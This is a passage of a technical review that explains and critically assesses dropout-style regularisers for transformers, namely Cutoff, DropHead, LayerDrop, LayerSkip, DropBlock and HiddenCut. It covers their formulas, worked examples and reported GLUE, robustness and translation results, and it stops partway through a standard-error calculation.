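*A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Data Augmentation Approach for Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea for fine-tuning under the name Cutoff. Cutoff zeroes parts of the input embedding matrix, which has one row per token and one column per vector entry, in one of three ways. Token cutoff zeroes random rows, including their position and segment vectors. Feature cutoff zeroes random columns, so every token loses the same entries but no word disappears entirely. Span cutoff zeroes a run of neighbouring rows.

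For a text of L tokens and a cutoff ratio ρ, the removed span has length l = ⌊ρL⌋ and starts at a random position from 0 to L − l. With 20 tokens and a ratio of 0.1, the span covers two tokens and has 19 possible starting positions. If "not good" appears in the middle of the text, only one of these positions removes "not" and keeps "good", a chance of 5.3 per cent. Dropping tokens independently at the same rate does this 9 per cent of the time. Removing a span is therefore less likely to reverse the meaning of this kind of phrase, but more likely to remove the whole phrase (5.3 per cent against 1 per cent).

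Training uses both the original text x and N cut copies x₁ to x_N. With CE for cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, the loss is

Loss = CE(x) + a Σᵢ CE(xᵢ) + b · JS

The last term is a consistency loss, which penalises differences between the model's predictions for versions of the same input. Let p₀ be the prediction for the original, p₁ to p_N the predictions for the copies, and p̄ the average of them all. Then

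JS = (1 / (N + 1)) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄), with KL(p ‖ p̄) = Σ_y p(y) ln(p(y) / p̄(y))

where the first sum runs from 0 to N and the second over the labels y. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.5 for a single cut copy, the average is 0.7, the two KL values are 0.116 and 0.087, and the consistency loss is about 0.10. It would be zero if the predictions agreed. The loss can fall because the model becomes more confident about the copy or because it becomes less confident about the original. If the cut removed the only word that supports the label, the second change would make the model trust good evidence less.

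Shen and colleagues justify the consistency loss with an inequality from research on learning from several views of the same data, in which the rate of disagreement between two predictions is an upper limit on the error rate of each. The inequality requires further conditions, because a model that labels every review positive makes consistent predictions but is wrong about every negative review. Shen and colleagues note that their cut copies overlap and so are not independent views. The cross-entropy terms, which use the correct labels, keep the model from making consistent but wrong predictions.

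### Cutoff's results

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the GLUE tasks. The table gives the base model's development-set scores on four of the eight tasks. The scores are accuracies for the first three and a correlation for CoLA.

| Method | MNLI | RTE | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.6 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 63.6 |
| Token cutoff | 88.2 | 81.2 | 95.1 | 64.1 |
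| Feature cutoff | 88.2 | 81.6 | 95.3 | 63.6 |
| Span cutoff | 88.4 | 82.3 | 95.4 | 64.7 |

Span cutoff did best, and its largest gain was on RTE, which has little training data. With the large model, it averaged 90.3 over all eight tasks, compared with 90.1 for back-translation, which rewrites training examples by translating them into another language and back, and 90.0 for SMART, which trains on small harmful changes to the word vectors. These gaps are tiny, and Shen and colleagues chose the loss weights on validation data, so part of span cutoff's lead may come from tuning.

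The CoLA scores are surprising, since deletion should do the most damage there. Span cutoff raised the base model's score by 1.1 points and the large model's from 68.0 to 71.5. One possible reason is that the span length is rounded down. At a ratio of 0.1, a text of fewer than ten tokens loses nothing, and many CoLA sentences are short. Another is that zeroed rows show where words are missing, so the model may learn to judge the words around the gap. Neither explanation has much support without a test that compares Cutoff with outright deletion on the same sentences.

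Most of the gain on MNLI seems to come from training on the cut copies. Span cutoff scored 88.21 per cent without the consistency loss and 88.36 per cent with the best weight for that loss. This 0.15-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.24 points that Zhou, Nie and colleagues found between BERT runs on MNLI. The consistency loss helped more in German-to-English translation, where it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 36.7 to 37.6.

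Shen and colleagues tried cutoff ratios from 0.05 to 0.4 on MNLI. The best ratios were 0.15 for tokens, 0.2 for features and 0.1 for spans. They suggest that larger cuts help less because the original label may no longer fit the cut text. With one cut copy per example, the model processes twice as many texts per step, although they claim in their conclusion that cutoff adds no computational overhead. A fair baseline would therefore get about twice the training time.

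### Evidence on robustness

The GLUE results measure in-distribution accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested span cutoff on harder data, using RoBERTa-base models fine-tuned on GLUE tasks. Compared with plain fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 85.5 per cent on a contrast set of film reviews, from 88.4 to 89.2 on counterfactually edited reviews, from 38.4 to 38.8 on PAWS-QQP and from 67.8 to 68.4 on HANS, but fell from 31.2 to 31.1 on Adversarial NLI. The gains amount to five or six examples on each of the review sets and about three on PAWS-QQP. The HANS gain of 0.6 points is well within the variation between training runs seen with BERT. These results are compatible with a small benefit but too weak to establish one.

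Chen and colleagues attribute Cutoff's weak results on PAWS-QQP and HANS to its removal of decisive clues from the input, so their own method, HiddenCut, cuts inside the network instead. The cause may be simpler. Both datasets test whether a model uses word order and sentence structure, and training with missing words doesn't teach either.

*Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* (2025) replaces tokens with a default value during classifier training and leaves the loss function unchanged. The rationale is the usual one, that masking reduces reliance on specific tokens and encourages robustness to different wording.

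*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) covers a related method, BPE-dropout, which randomly splits words into smaller pieces than usual without deleting any text. Llama-1b, a small generative model, handled unusual splits better after fine-tuning with BPE-dropout than after ordinary fine-tuning, even when the splits were chosen to make it fail. Methods that choose more evenly among the possible splits did as well or better at comparable strengths. These results may be relevant to typos, since a misspelt word also breaks into unusual pieces. But BPE-dropout doesn't change the spelling, so its effect on typos would need to be tested on misspelt text.

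Randomly replacing tokens doesn't necessarily stop a model from memorising its training texts. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers fine-tuned generative models on versions of a text with random tokens swapped in, and the models learned to complete the original word for word. When one token in three was replaced on average, larger models tended to need fewer training steps to do this. A word missing from one version is usually present in another, so a model that sees enough versions can piece the whole text together. A classifier trained with word dropout over many passes could do much the same.

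## Dropping attention heads and whole layers

DropHead removes attention heads and LayerDrop removes whole layers, but both leave the input text unchanged. The model therefore receives every word of a review that contains "not very good", so the label still fits the input. Both methods make a model more tolerant of missing parts and can slightly raise accuracy on ordinary test data. There seems to be no direct evidence that either helps on text from a new domain or on text written to fool the model.

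### Head domination

A trained transformer often depends mainly on a few of its attention heads. In 2019, Voita et al. and Michel et al. each found that removing many of the others barely affects performance. Zhou et al., who introduced DropHead, add that this pattern appears very early in training. A plausible reason is that the rest of the network adapts to whichever heads happen to be useful at the start. The other heads then have few errors to correct, so they learn little.

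Ordinary dropout does little to stop one attention head from dominating, because it removes scattered numbers and leaves the dominant head mostly intact. In Zhou and colleagues' English-to-German translation tests, adding ordinary dropout to the attention layers left the BLEU score at 28.7. DropHead raised it to 29.2, or 29.4 when the drop rate varied, and combining the two kinds of dropout gave no further gain.

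### The mask and the rescaling

At each training step, DropHead draws a mask for every layer with one entry per head. With H heads and a drop rate of q, each entry ξᵢ is independently 0 with probability q and 1 otherwise. The layer multiplies each head's whole output by its entry, joins the results and applies its usual output matrix W. It then divides by γ, the share of heads that remain:

Output = [ξ₁ head₁ ; … ; ξ_H head_H] W / γ, with γ = (ξ₁ + … + ξ_H) / H

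The paper calls p the dropout rate but draws each entry from a Bernoulli(p) distribution. An entry of 1 keeps the head, so as written, a rate of 0.1 would keep only 10 per cent of the heads. The probability of a 1 should be 1 − p.

With 12 heads and a drop rate of 0.1, a layer keeps 10.8 heads on average, and the chance that it loses none is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent.

| Heads dropped in a layer | Probability | Factor applied to the remaining heads |
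|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 1 |
| 1 | 38% | 1.09 |
| 2 | 23% | 1.2 |
| 3 or more | 11% | 1.33 or more |

BERT-base has 144 heads across its 12 layers, so a training step at this rate drops about 14 of them. The model uses all 144 at inference, but in only about one training step in four million.

DropHead divides by the share of heads actually kept, so a layer that loses none behaves normally. Ordinary dropout would divide by the expected share, 0.9, every time. DropHead's factors for the 12 heads, counting a dropped head as zero, always add up to 12, so each head's factor averages 1. But the rescaling treats all heads as equally important. If one head supplies most of a layer's output, multiplying the other 11 by 1.09 won't make up for its loss. The model has to learn to manage without it, which is the purpose of the method.

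BERT adds a bias after multiplying by W, so the code should divide by γ before that multiplication, as in the paper's pseudocode. Dividing afterwards would enlarge the bias too. If the mask removes every head, γ is zero and the code should draw a new mask. This almost never happens with 12 heads at a rate of 0.1, but it can with few heads and a high rate.

### The V-shaped schedule

Zhou and colleagues also vary the drop rate during training. It starts at its maximum, falls linearly to zero during warm-up (the opening stage, when the learning rate climbs to its full value), and then rises linearly back to the maximum by the end of training. The high rate at the start is meant to prevent a few heads from dominating, and the high rate at the end is meant to limit overfitting. The lower rate in between lets the model fit the data.

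The BERT runs lasted ten passes over the data, the first of which was warm-up. With a maximum drop rate of 0.1, the rate would fall to zero over the first pass and climb back over the other nine. The average rate would then be 0.05, so the schedule also halves the amount of dropping compared with a constant rate of 0.1.

The translation tests suggest that the shape of the dropout schedule matters as well as its average rate. The V-shaped schedule gave 29.4 BLEU and a constant rate gave 29.2. With the same average rate as the V, a schedule that only rose gave 29.0 and one that only fell gave 28.7, the same as training without DropHead. The V-shaped and rising schedules differ mainly during warm-up, so the 0.4-point gap between them must come from the V's heavy dropping at the start or from chance.

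Those translation models started from random weights. A pretrained model has already passed the stage at which a few heads become dominant, so the argument for a high drop rate at the start of fine-tuning is much weaker.

*Not All Attention Is All You Need* (2021) describes a related schedule for fine-tuning RoBERTa, which drops individual attention weights instead of whole heads. On QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, the drop rate starts at 0.6 in every layer and then changes at a different speed in each. Scores rose by 0.6 points on QNLI and 0.8 on CoLA. The speeds were chosen to match patterns from a more elaborate, learned version of the method, so someone with a new task couldn't look them up.

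### DropHead's accuracy results

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on seven classification datasets and reported the median of five runs. They also trained a smaller six-layer transformer from scratch on the same data. On the IMDB film reviews, DropHead raised BERT's accuracy from 94.60 to 95.22 per cent, and scheduled DropHead raised it to 95.48. The table's last two columns give the share of errors that scheduled DropHead removed, calculated from the reported accuracies.

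| Dataset | BERT-base | With DropHead | With schedule | Errors removed, BERT | Errors removed, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94.60 | 95.22 | 95.48 | 16% | 12% |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 97.61 | 97.77 | 97.92 | 13% | 14% |
| AG's News (topics) | 94.75 | 94.90 | 94.95 | 4% | 7% |
| DBPedia (topics) | 99.30 | 99.35 | 99.41 | 16% | 17% |
| TREC (question types) | 97.20 | 97.60 | 97.80 | 21% | 19% |
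| Yahoo (question topics) | 77.58 | 78.05 | 77.93 | 2% | 5% |
| SNLI (inference) | 90.73 | 90.85 | 90.92 | 2% | 5% |

According to the paper's abstract, the gain in text classification is around 1.0 point, but the average gain with the schedule is 0.8 points for the transformer trained from scratch and only 0.4 for BERT. The strongest BERT result is on IMDB, where a gain of 0.88 points on 25,000 test reviews amounts to 220 more correct answers. It is also the only BERT gain that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The TREC gain is similar in size but comes from three questions out of 500.

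Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gains with BERT. BERT may already be close to the best achievable accuracy on these datasets, or its dominant heads may have formed during pretraining, which didn't use DropHead. On IMDB, Yelp, DBPedia and TREC, DropHead removed about the same share of errors with and without pretraining, so BERT seems to gain less on these datasets only because it already makes fewer errors. On AG's News, Yahoo and SNLI, the share removed with BERT was about half the share removed without pretraining, or less, which fits the second explanation better. Pretraining a model with DropHead would test that explanation directly, but Zhou and colleagues left this for future work.

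Adding DropHead may also require reducing other dropout. For translation, Zhou and colleagues set the head drop rate to 0.2 and lowered the dropout rate in the feed-forward layers from 0.3 to 0.2, based on development data.

### Removing the dominant head

Zhou and colleagues separately tested whether their translation models relied more evenly on their heads, since better accuracy alone doesn't prove this. They switched off one head at a time and defined each layer's dominant head as the one whose removal hurt performance most. In the attention that connects the decoder to the encoder, removing the dominant head lowered the BLEU score by an average of 1.05 points after ordinary training, 0.79 after DropHead and 0.70 with the schedule. Within the encoder, which processes the source sentence, the drop was 0.47 points after ordinary training and 0.28 with the schedule.

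The models trained with DropHead also kept more of their BLEU score when Zhou and colleagues pruned many heads at once, starting with those estimated to matter least. This makes DropHead useful for shrinking a model. Neither result quite proves that these models rely on their heads more evenly, because DropHead removed heads throughout their training. A model could still rely mainly on one head and have learned to compensate when that head is absent.

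### How LayerDrop skips a layer

In 2016, Huang and colleagues introduced stochastic depth, which speeds up the training of very deep image networks by skipping random layers. Fan, Grave and Joulin adapted the idea to transformers as LayerDrop in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*. They wanted to train one large model that users could later cut to whatever depth their hardware allowed.

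The residual connection makes skipping possible. Wang, Xiao and Zhu (2020), in *Training Flexible Depth Model by Multi-Task Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, write the operation as

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + Qᵢ · Layer(xᵢ)

where xᵢ holds the hidden states that enter layer i, and Qᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. When Qᵢ is 0, the next layer simply receives xᵢ. Suppose two entries of a hidden state are (3, −1) and the layer would add (0.5, 2). The next layer receives (3.5, 1) if the layer is active and (3, −1) if it isn't.

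This formula doesn't scale up the layers that remain. A 24-layer model with a drop rate of 0.2 has 19.2 active layers on average during training, and all 24 are active in only 0.5 per cent of training passes. At inference all 24 are active, so the later layers receive a larger sum than they usually did in training. The normalisation steps inside a transformer probably offset part of the difference.

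Fan and colleagues derive the drop rate from the depth the user wants. For a model with N layers that will later run with r of them, the rate that matches training to use is

p = 1 − r / N

Cutting 24 layers to 12 therefore calls for a rate of 0.5. In practice, the models could be pruned more heavily than this formula suggests, so the paper uses 0.2 in most of its experiments and recommends 0.5 for very small final models. At a rate of 0.2, a 24-layer model trains with 12 or fewer active layers in only about one pass in a thousand.

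Skipping half the layers also makes training almost twice as fast. Dropping heads saves no time, because a layer computes its heads in parallel. Fan and colleagues found that, on a language-modelling task, dropping heads alone worked less well than dropping layers, although combining the two helped.

### Pruning every other layer

After training with LayerDrop, one still has to choose which layers to remove. Fan and colleagues' main strategy is to remove every other layer, which leaves the remaining layers evenly spaced. They also searched for the best combination on validation data and tried learning a separate drop rate for each layer, but neither method worked much better. Removing a block of neighbouring layers clearly hurt performance, especially when the block was the first or last half of the model. The input and output layers mattered most in their tests.

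For a pruning rate of p, the paper's rule removes every layer whose number is divisible by ⌊1/p⌋ (1/p rounded down). A rate of 0.5 removes every second layer, and a rate of 0.2 removes every fifth. The rule fails for rates above 0.5, because ⌊1/p⌋ is then 1 and every layer is removed. Keeping a quarter of the layers (p = 0.75) therefore requires listing them by hand.

The table compares six-layer models. The first was pretrained at that size, and the others came from 12-layer models pretrained with LayerDrop and then cut in half. Fan and colleagues then fine-tuned all the six-layer models on each task.

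| Six-layer model | MNLI | MRPC | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa pretrained with six layers | 82.3 | 82.5 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| Pruned from LayerDrop | 82.9 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
| Pruned from LayerDrop, more pretraining data | 84.1 | 86.1 | 89.5 | 93.2 |

Pruning does at least as well as pretraining a small model on three of the four tasks, and one pretrained model can be pruned to several sizes. The results are less favourable at three layers. With the same pretraining data, the pruned model scored slightly higher than a three-layer model trained from scratch on MNLI and SST-2, but lower on MRPC (75.1 against 79.4).

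Wang and colleagues tested more severe pruning by training translation models with 12 encoder and six decoder layers, then translating with as few as one of each. An ordinary model cut this far scored a useless 0.14 BLEU, whereas a model trained at that size scored 30.36. In their main comparison, where all models learned from the output of a larger one, a LayerDrop model cut to the smallest size scored 3.04 points below a model trained at that size. At full depth, LayerDrop beat ordinary training by 0.49 points.

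Wang and colleagues conclude that LayerDrop performs worse when the share of layers removed is far from the share dropped in training. Part of the problem is that a six-layer network, for example, has 20 different three-layer versions, and training is divided among all of them even though the user will run only one. Wang and colleagues instead trained a fixed version for each depth they wanted, and this beat LayerDrop at 22 of the 24 depth combinations they tried. Someone who already knows the final depth therefore has little reason to train with random ones.

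### RoBERTa with and without LayerDrop

The results without pruning are more relevant to a reader who wants better accuracy from a full-size model. Fan and colleagues pretrained 24-layer RoBERTa models with and without LayerDrop, then fine-tuned them.

| Pretraining data | Model | MNLI | MRPC | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books and Wikipedia | RoBERTa | 89.0 | 90.2 | 93.9 | 95.3 |
| Books and Wikipedia | With LayerDrop | 89.2 | 90.2 | 94.2 | 95.4 |
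| More data | RoBERTa | 90.2 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 96.4 |
| More data | With LayerDrop | 90.1 | 91.0 | 94.7 | 96.8 |

On MNLI, LayerDrop gained 0.2 points with the smaller dataset and lost 0.1 with the larger one. Both differences are smaller than the usual variation between seeds. The largest gain, 0.4 points on SST-2, amounts to three or four more sentences classified correctly in a development set of about 900. These results show that LayerDrop does no harm at full depth, but they don't establish a benefit.

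LayerDrop had a clearer effect on models that were hard to train. A translation model with 12 encoder layers failed to train without LayerDrop but reached 30.2 BLEU with it, compared with 29.6 for a six-layer encoder with LayerDrop. Fan and colleagues note that better initialisation might also have solved the problem. This benefit of LayerDrop doesn't apply to fine-tuning a standard pretrained encoder, because that encoder has already been trained successfully.

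### Adding LayerDrop only at fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues used LayerDrop during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Most people instead start from a public model that was pretrained with every layer present. Its layers have adapted to the output of the ones before them, and fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves few steps to change this. RTE, for example, has 2,500 training examples, so three epochs in batches of 32 take about 235 steps. With 12 layers and a drop rate of 0.2, the model would run at full depth in only 7 per cent of its forward passes. A rate of 0.1 raises that to 28 per cent and is a more sensible place to start.

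Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *UniDrop*, provide the closest evidence on this use. They fine-tuned an ordinary RoBERTa-base with three kinds of dropout at once: LayerDrop at 0.1, additional standard dropout inside the layers, and word dropout on half of the training texts. They then removed one kind at a time.

| RoBERTa-base | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.1 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 89.0 |
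| All three kinds of dropout | 87.8 | 93.2 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
| Without LayerDrop | 87.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 89.5 |

Removing LayerDrop lowered scores by 0.1 to 0.9 points, and by 0.2 to 0.7 with RoBERTa-large. All eight comparisons favour LayerDrop, which is encouraging, but the largest loss, on MRPC, amounts to about four sentence pairs in a development set of some 400. The comparisons measure only what LayerDrop adds to two other regularisers, not how well it works alone.

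In the same paper's small German-to-English translation models, which were trained from scratch, LayerDrop in the decoder raised the score from 35.46 to 35.99 BLEU, but LayerDrop in the encoder lowered it to 35.24. Wu and colleagues call the encoder result surprising and don't explain it. LayerDrop seemed to help RoBERTa, which is also an encoder, so the effect probably depends on the task or on pretraining. It is safest to try LayerDrop at a low rate and remove it if it lowers development accuracy.

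### LayerSkip and early exit

By 2024, layer dropping had spread to generative models, again for speed. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) used it to let Llama models stop early, predicting a token after running only the first few layers. An ordinary model does this badly because its output layer was trained only on the final hidden states.

LayerSkip makes two changes to training. The first is a drop rate that rises with depth, so that the model comes to rely less on its last layers. In a network of L layers numbered from 0, the rate for layer l during fine-tuning is

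p(l) = p_max · (2^(l / (L − 1)) − 1)

This gives a dropout rate of zero for the first layer and p_max for the last. With 32 layers and a p_max of 0.1, layer 16 has a rate of about 0.043, and a pass skips 1.4 layers on average. LayerDrop at a uniform rate of 0.2 would skip 6.4. The other change is an early-exit loss, which also trains the shared output layer to predict the next token from the hidden states of earlier layers, giving more weight to later layers.

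Early predictions are fast but less accurate, so Elhoushi and colleagues use them as drafts. The first few layers generate several tokens, and the remaining layers then check them all in one pass. The model keeps the draft tokens up to the first one that differs from the full network's prediction, replaces that one, and starts again. Because the drafting layers belong to the same network, the check can reuse their calculations. The method made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast, depending on the model and task.

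The speedup can reduce accuracy. Elhoushi and colleagues fine-tuned a 24-layer Llama model with 1.5 billion weights to turn everyday requests into structured commands. The full model got 85.9 per cent of the commands exactly right with ordinary fine-tuning and 82.9 per cent with LayerSkip. The LayerSkip model still got 79.4 per cent right when stopped at layer 12, whereas the ordinary model produced no correct commands when stopped early. Checking the drafts doesn't recover the lost three points, because the full LayerSkip model does the checking.

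Llama 3 8B lost more accuracy. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5 to 60.5 per cent after further pretraining with LayerSkip. Elhoushi and colleagues suspect that its early layers were so far from producing usable predictions that correcting them disturbed the rest of the model. These figures combine the effects of layer dropping and the early-exit loss, and the Llama 3 comparison also involves extra training data, so they don't isolate the effect of layer dropping. Still, they make it risky to assume that a pretrained model will keep its accuracy after such changes. Elhoushi and colleagues recommend tuning the settings carefully to protect the full model's accuracy.

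### Does tolerance of missing parts help with unfamiliar text?

Zhou and colleagues (DropHead) and Fan and colleagues (LayerDrop) tested robustness only by removing attention heads or layers from the model, and they used ordinary text from the same sources as the training data. Neither paper reports accuracy on shifted or adversarial text, and a brief search found no later test of either method that does. The main comparison of regularisers on robustness tests omits both methods.

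The case for expecting a benefit therefore rests on theory. Wu and colleagues calculate what happens to the training loss when dropout removes the whole output h of a layer with probability p. In their approximation, this adds a penalty proportional to

p · hᵀ H h

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to h. Large second derivatives mean that a small change in h can change the loss sharply. Penalising them should make predictions steadier when something disturbs the hidden states, and a reworded sentence does disturb them.

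The argument is suggestive but has weak points. The approximation is accurate only for small changes, and removing a layer's entire output isn't a small change. The calculation also sets h to zero, while LayerDrop keeps the layer's input through the residual connection. An attacker's word swap, or a review from a different industry, may also move the hidden states far beyond the region where the penalty has any effect.

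*DropAttention* (2019) gives a more intuitive argument for dropping parts of the attention pattern. Higher drop rates spread each head's attention over more of the text and make the heads more alike, so the model no longer has to rely on a single head. The paper suggests that this can increase robustness.

Having similar heads helps a model cope with losing one of them, but it may not stop the model from relying on a shortcut. The sentiment classifier in the earlier example treats "not" as a sign of a bad review, and every head in a layer can attend to that word. If DropHead removes the head that usually passes on this clue, the model may compensate most easily by having a second head pass it on too. The model then handles missing heads very well but still misreads "not a dull moment". LayerDrop could have the same effect, with several layers learning to pass on the same misleading clue.

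The opposite could also happen. If the dominant heads carry the shortcut and weaker ones carry something more reliable, such as the link between "not" and the word it negates, then dropping the dominant heads would give the weaker ones more chance to learn. Testing this on a model the size of BERT-base would take fairly little compute. It would require a few dozen fine-tuning runs with DropHead and as many without it, scored on the HANS examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails.

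## HiddenCut: cutting spans of hidden states

During training, HiddenCut erases the hidden states of several neighbouring tokens at every layer. Word dropout instead removes words from the input, while DropHead and LayerDrop remove parts of the network. Chen and colleagues tested HiddenCut's robustness directly, using edited reviews, questions with swapped words and other data that expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. It scored higher than plain fine-tuning and span cutoff on all five of these tests. Each gain is small enough to be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all five together.

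### Why scattered dropout hides so little

Chen and colleagues proposed HiddenCut, reasoning that a network can recover deleted units from their neighbours. In "the soup was cold and greasy", for example, the hidden states of "cold", "and" and "greasy" may all show that the sentence is a complaint.

In a model that represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, the hidden matrix for a 40-token text contains 30,720 numbers. Ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.1 removes about 3,072 of them, scattered across the matrix, so every token keeps roughly 90 per cent of its vector. Erasing the entire vectors of four tokens removes the same amount but leaves the other 36 tokens intact.

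### DropBlock

The idea comes from *DropBlock* (Ghiasi, Lin and Le, 2018), which regularises convolutional networks for image recognition. These networks represent an image at each layer as a stack of grids called feature maps. Neighbouring entries in a grid hold closely related information, so dropping individual entries at random removes little of it. DropBlock therefore zeroes whole squares. If a square covers an animal's head, for example, the network has to use evidence from elsewhere in the picture.

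The method picks random centres and zeroes a square around each. For a map with sides of f entries, squares with sides of b entries and a keep probability of k, it picks each possible centre with probability

γ = ((1 − k) / b²) · f² / (f − b + 1)²

The last factor corrects for excluding centres too close to the edge. With f = 14, b = 7 and k = 0.9, γ is 0.00625. There are 64 possible centres, so the method drops 0.4 squares per map on average. Each square covers 49 entries, so if squares never overlapped, the method would drop an average of 19.6 of the 196 entries, or 10 per cent. The true share is slightly lower because squares can overlap. DropBlock then scales up the surviving entries to make up for the missing ones.

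On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, DropBlock raised the accuracy of a common network from 76.51 to 78.13 per cent, averaged over three runs. Ordinary dropout raised it to 76.80, and Cutout, which erases a square of the input image, left it almost unchanged at 76.52. Cutting inside the network therefore improved accuracy more than cutting the input, and Chen and colleagues make a similar claim for HiddenCut over Cutoff.

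Ghiasi and colleagues also dropped parts of the feature maps at test time. Networks trained by dropping scattered parts lost accuracy quickly when whole squares were dropped, while networks trained by dropping squares tolerated both kinds of dropping. The experiment tested tolerance of missing features rather than robustness to unfamiliar images.

*DropCluster* (2020) criticises DropBlock for always dropping the same shape, because regions of related entries vary in shape between feature maps. The objection is stronger for text. In "The plot, which took three hours to unfold, was dull", "dull" describes "plot", but seven words separate them. A convolution usually passes information only between nearby positions, whereas attention can copy it from any token to any other in a single layer. Cutting a span from a transformer's hidden states may therefore leave more of the span's information behind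 than cutting a square from a feature map does.

### The algorithm

During training, HiddenCut cuts a span of hidden states in each layer. Its two main settings are the cut ratio α, which sets the length of the span, and the selection ratio β, which sets how many tokens the span can start from.

1. Run the layer as usual and average the attention that each token receives. If A_h[k, i] is the weight that token k gives to token i in head h, and there are H heads, the average for token i is aᵢ = Σ_h Σ_k A_h[k, i] / (H · L).
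2. Rank the tokens by this average and keep the top βL.
3. Pick one of them at random as the start of the span.
4. Set the hidden states of αL tokens to zero, beginning with the start token and moving right.
5. Adjust the attention mask so that other tokens can't attend to the empty rows.
6. Pass the result to the next layer, which makes its own choice.

With 40 tokens, α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, the span is 4 tokens long and starts at one of the 16 tokens that receive the most attention. If it starts at token 12, HiddenCut removes the hidden states of tokens 12 to 15 in that layer. It removes no hidden states at inference.

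Attention determines only where the span starts. The next three tokens are cut too, however little attention they receive. A token's chance of losing its hidden state in a given layer is the number of top-16 tokens among itself and the three before it, divided by 16. This chance ranges from zero to 25 per cent and averages roughly 10. A cut ratio of 0.1 is more severe than it sounds, because a token with the average chance would lose its state at least once in 72 per cent of passes through a 12-layer model if the spans were chosen independently in each layer.

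The attention mask matters because a row of zeros can still receive attention weight. Suppose a token's scores for three others are 2, 1 and 0, and the third belongs to an empty row. The softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so 9 per cent of the average goes to a vector that may contain nothing useful. Masking the third token changes the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, which sum to 1, so the method needs no separate rescaling. As with a zeroed word embedding, attention in the next layer can still fill the empty row with information from other tokens.

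A new implementation should protect the special token that the classifier reads, because cutting it after the final layer would leave the classifier with no input. It also needs a rule for spans that start with fewer than αL tokens remaining. Some fast attention implementations don't store the attention weights that step 1 needs, so HiddenCut may require a slower one.

### Can the label survive the cut?

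HiddenCut makes its first cut after the first layer, so every word can influence the others before then. In "not very good", the hidden state of "good" may already reflect the negation by the time HiddenCut erases the hidden state of "not". The original label is therefore more likely to fit what remains than it is after word dropout or Cutoff. This is the main reason to expect HiddenCut to do better on tests such as PAWS-QQP and HANS, where a small change in wording determines the correct answer.

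The same reasoning weakens the original argument for cutting spans. If the rest of the network already encodes the meaning of "not", the cut hides little, much like ordinary dropout. If it doesn't, the cut removes "not", and the model trains on the wrong label. HiddenCut needs cases in between, where the cut removes the clue the model relies on most but leaves enough other evidence to justify the label.

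Choosing spans by attention strengthens both effects. It targets tokens the model relies on, which should discourage shortcuts more than erasing "the" or "of" would. But attention, like the gradients in adaptive word dropout, doesn't distinguish a shortcut from the real reason for a label.

### The three-part loss

HiddenCut processes each text with and without cuts, and trains on both. With one cut pass, the loss has the same form as Cutoff's:

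Loss = CE(full) + a · CE(cut) + b · JS(full, cut)

The third term is again the consistency loss, and a and b are weights.

Suppose the model gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.9 on the full pass and 0.6 on the cut pass. The two cross-entropy terms are 0.105 and 0.511. The average prediction is 0.75, which makes the consistency loss 0.063. With both weights set to 1, the total loss is 0.68, and the cross-entropy of the cut pass accounts for three quarters of the total. In this example, HiddenCut is mostly ordinary training on cut hidden states, with a small added penalty for disagreement between the two passes.

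### Results on RoBERTa-base

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the GLUE tasks and evaluated it on five harder test sets. The scores are accuracies, except the GLUE average, which includes two correlations.

| Test | Plain fine-tuning | Span cutoff | HiddenCut | Gain over plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average, development sets | 86.3 | 87.3 | 87.8 | 1.5 |
| Film reviews, contrast set | 84.6 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 3.2 |
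| Film reviews, counterfactually edited | 88.4 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 2.0 |
| PAWS-QQP | 38.4 | 38.8 | 41.5 | 3.1 |
| HANS | 67.8 | 68.4 | 71.2 | 3.4 |
| Adversarial NLI | 31.2 | 31.1 | 32.8 | 1.6 |

The gains on all five harder sets are larger than the average gain on GLUE, as expected if the method specifically improves robustness. About three fifths of the GLUE gain comes from RTE, which rose from 78.7 to 83.4, and CoLA, which rose from 63.6 to 66.2. On MNLI, which has far more training data, HiddenCut scored 88.2, compared with 87.6 for plain fine-tuning and 88.4 for span cutoff.

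The GLUE comparison may combine results from separate experiments. The scores for plain fine-tuning and Cutoff are nearly identical to those Shen and colleagues published a year earlier, and two people worked on both papers. This suggests that Chen and colleagues reused the old scores. If so, small differences in software or tuning could also have affected the gap between HiddenCut and these two baselines.

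### How much could be luck?

Chen and colleagues report one score for each method on each test and don't show how the scores vary across training runs, so estimating how much chance affected them requires other evidence.

The contrast set has 588 examples, and the gain of 3.2 points amounts to about 19 reviews. If the two models had been tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be

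√((0.846 × 0.154 + 0.878 × 0.122) / 588) = 0.020

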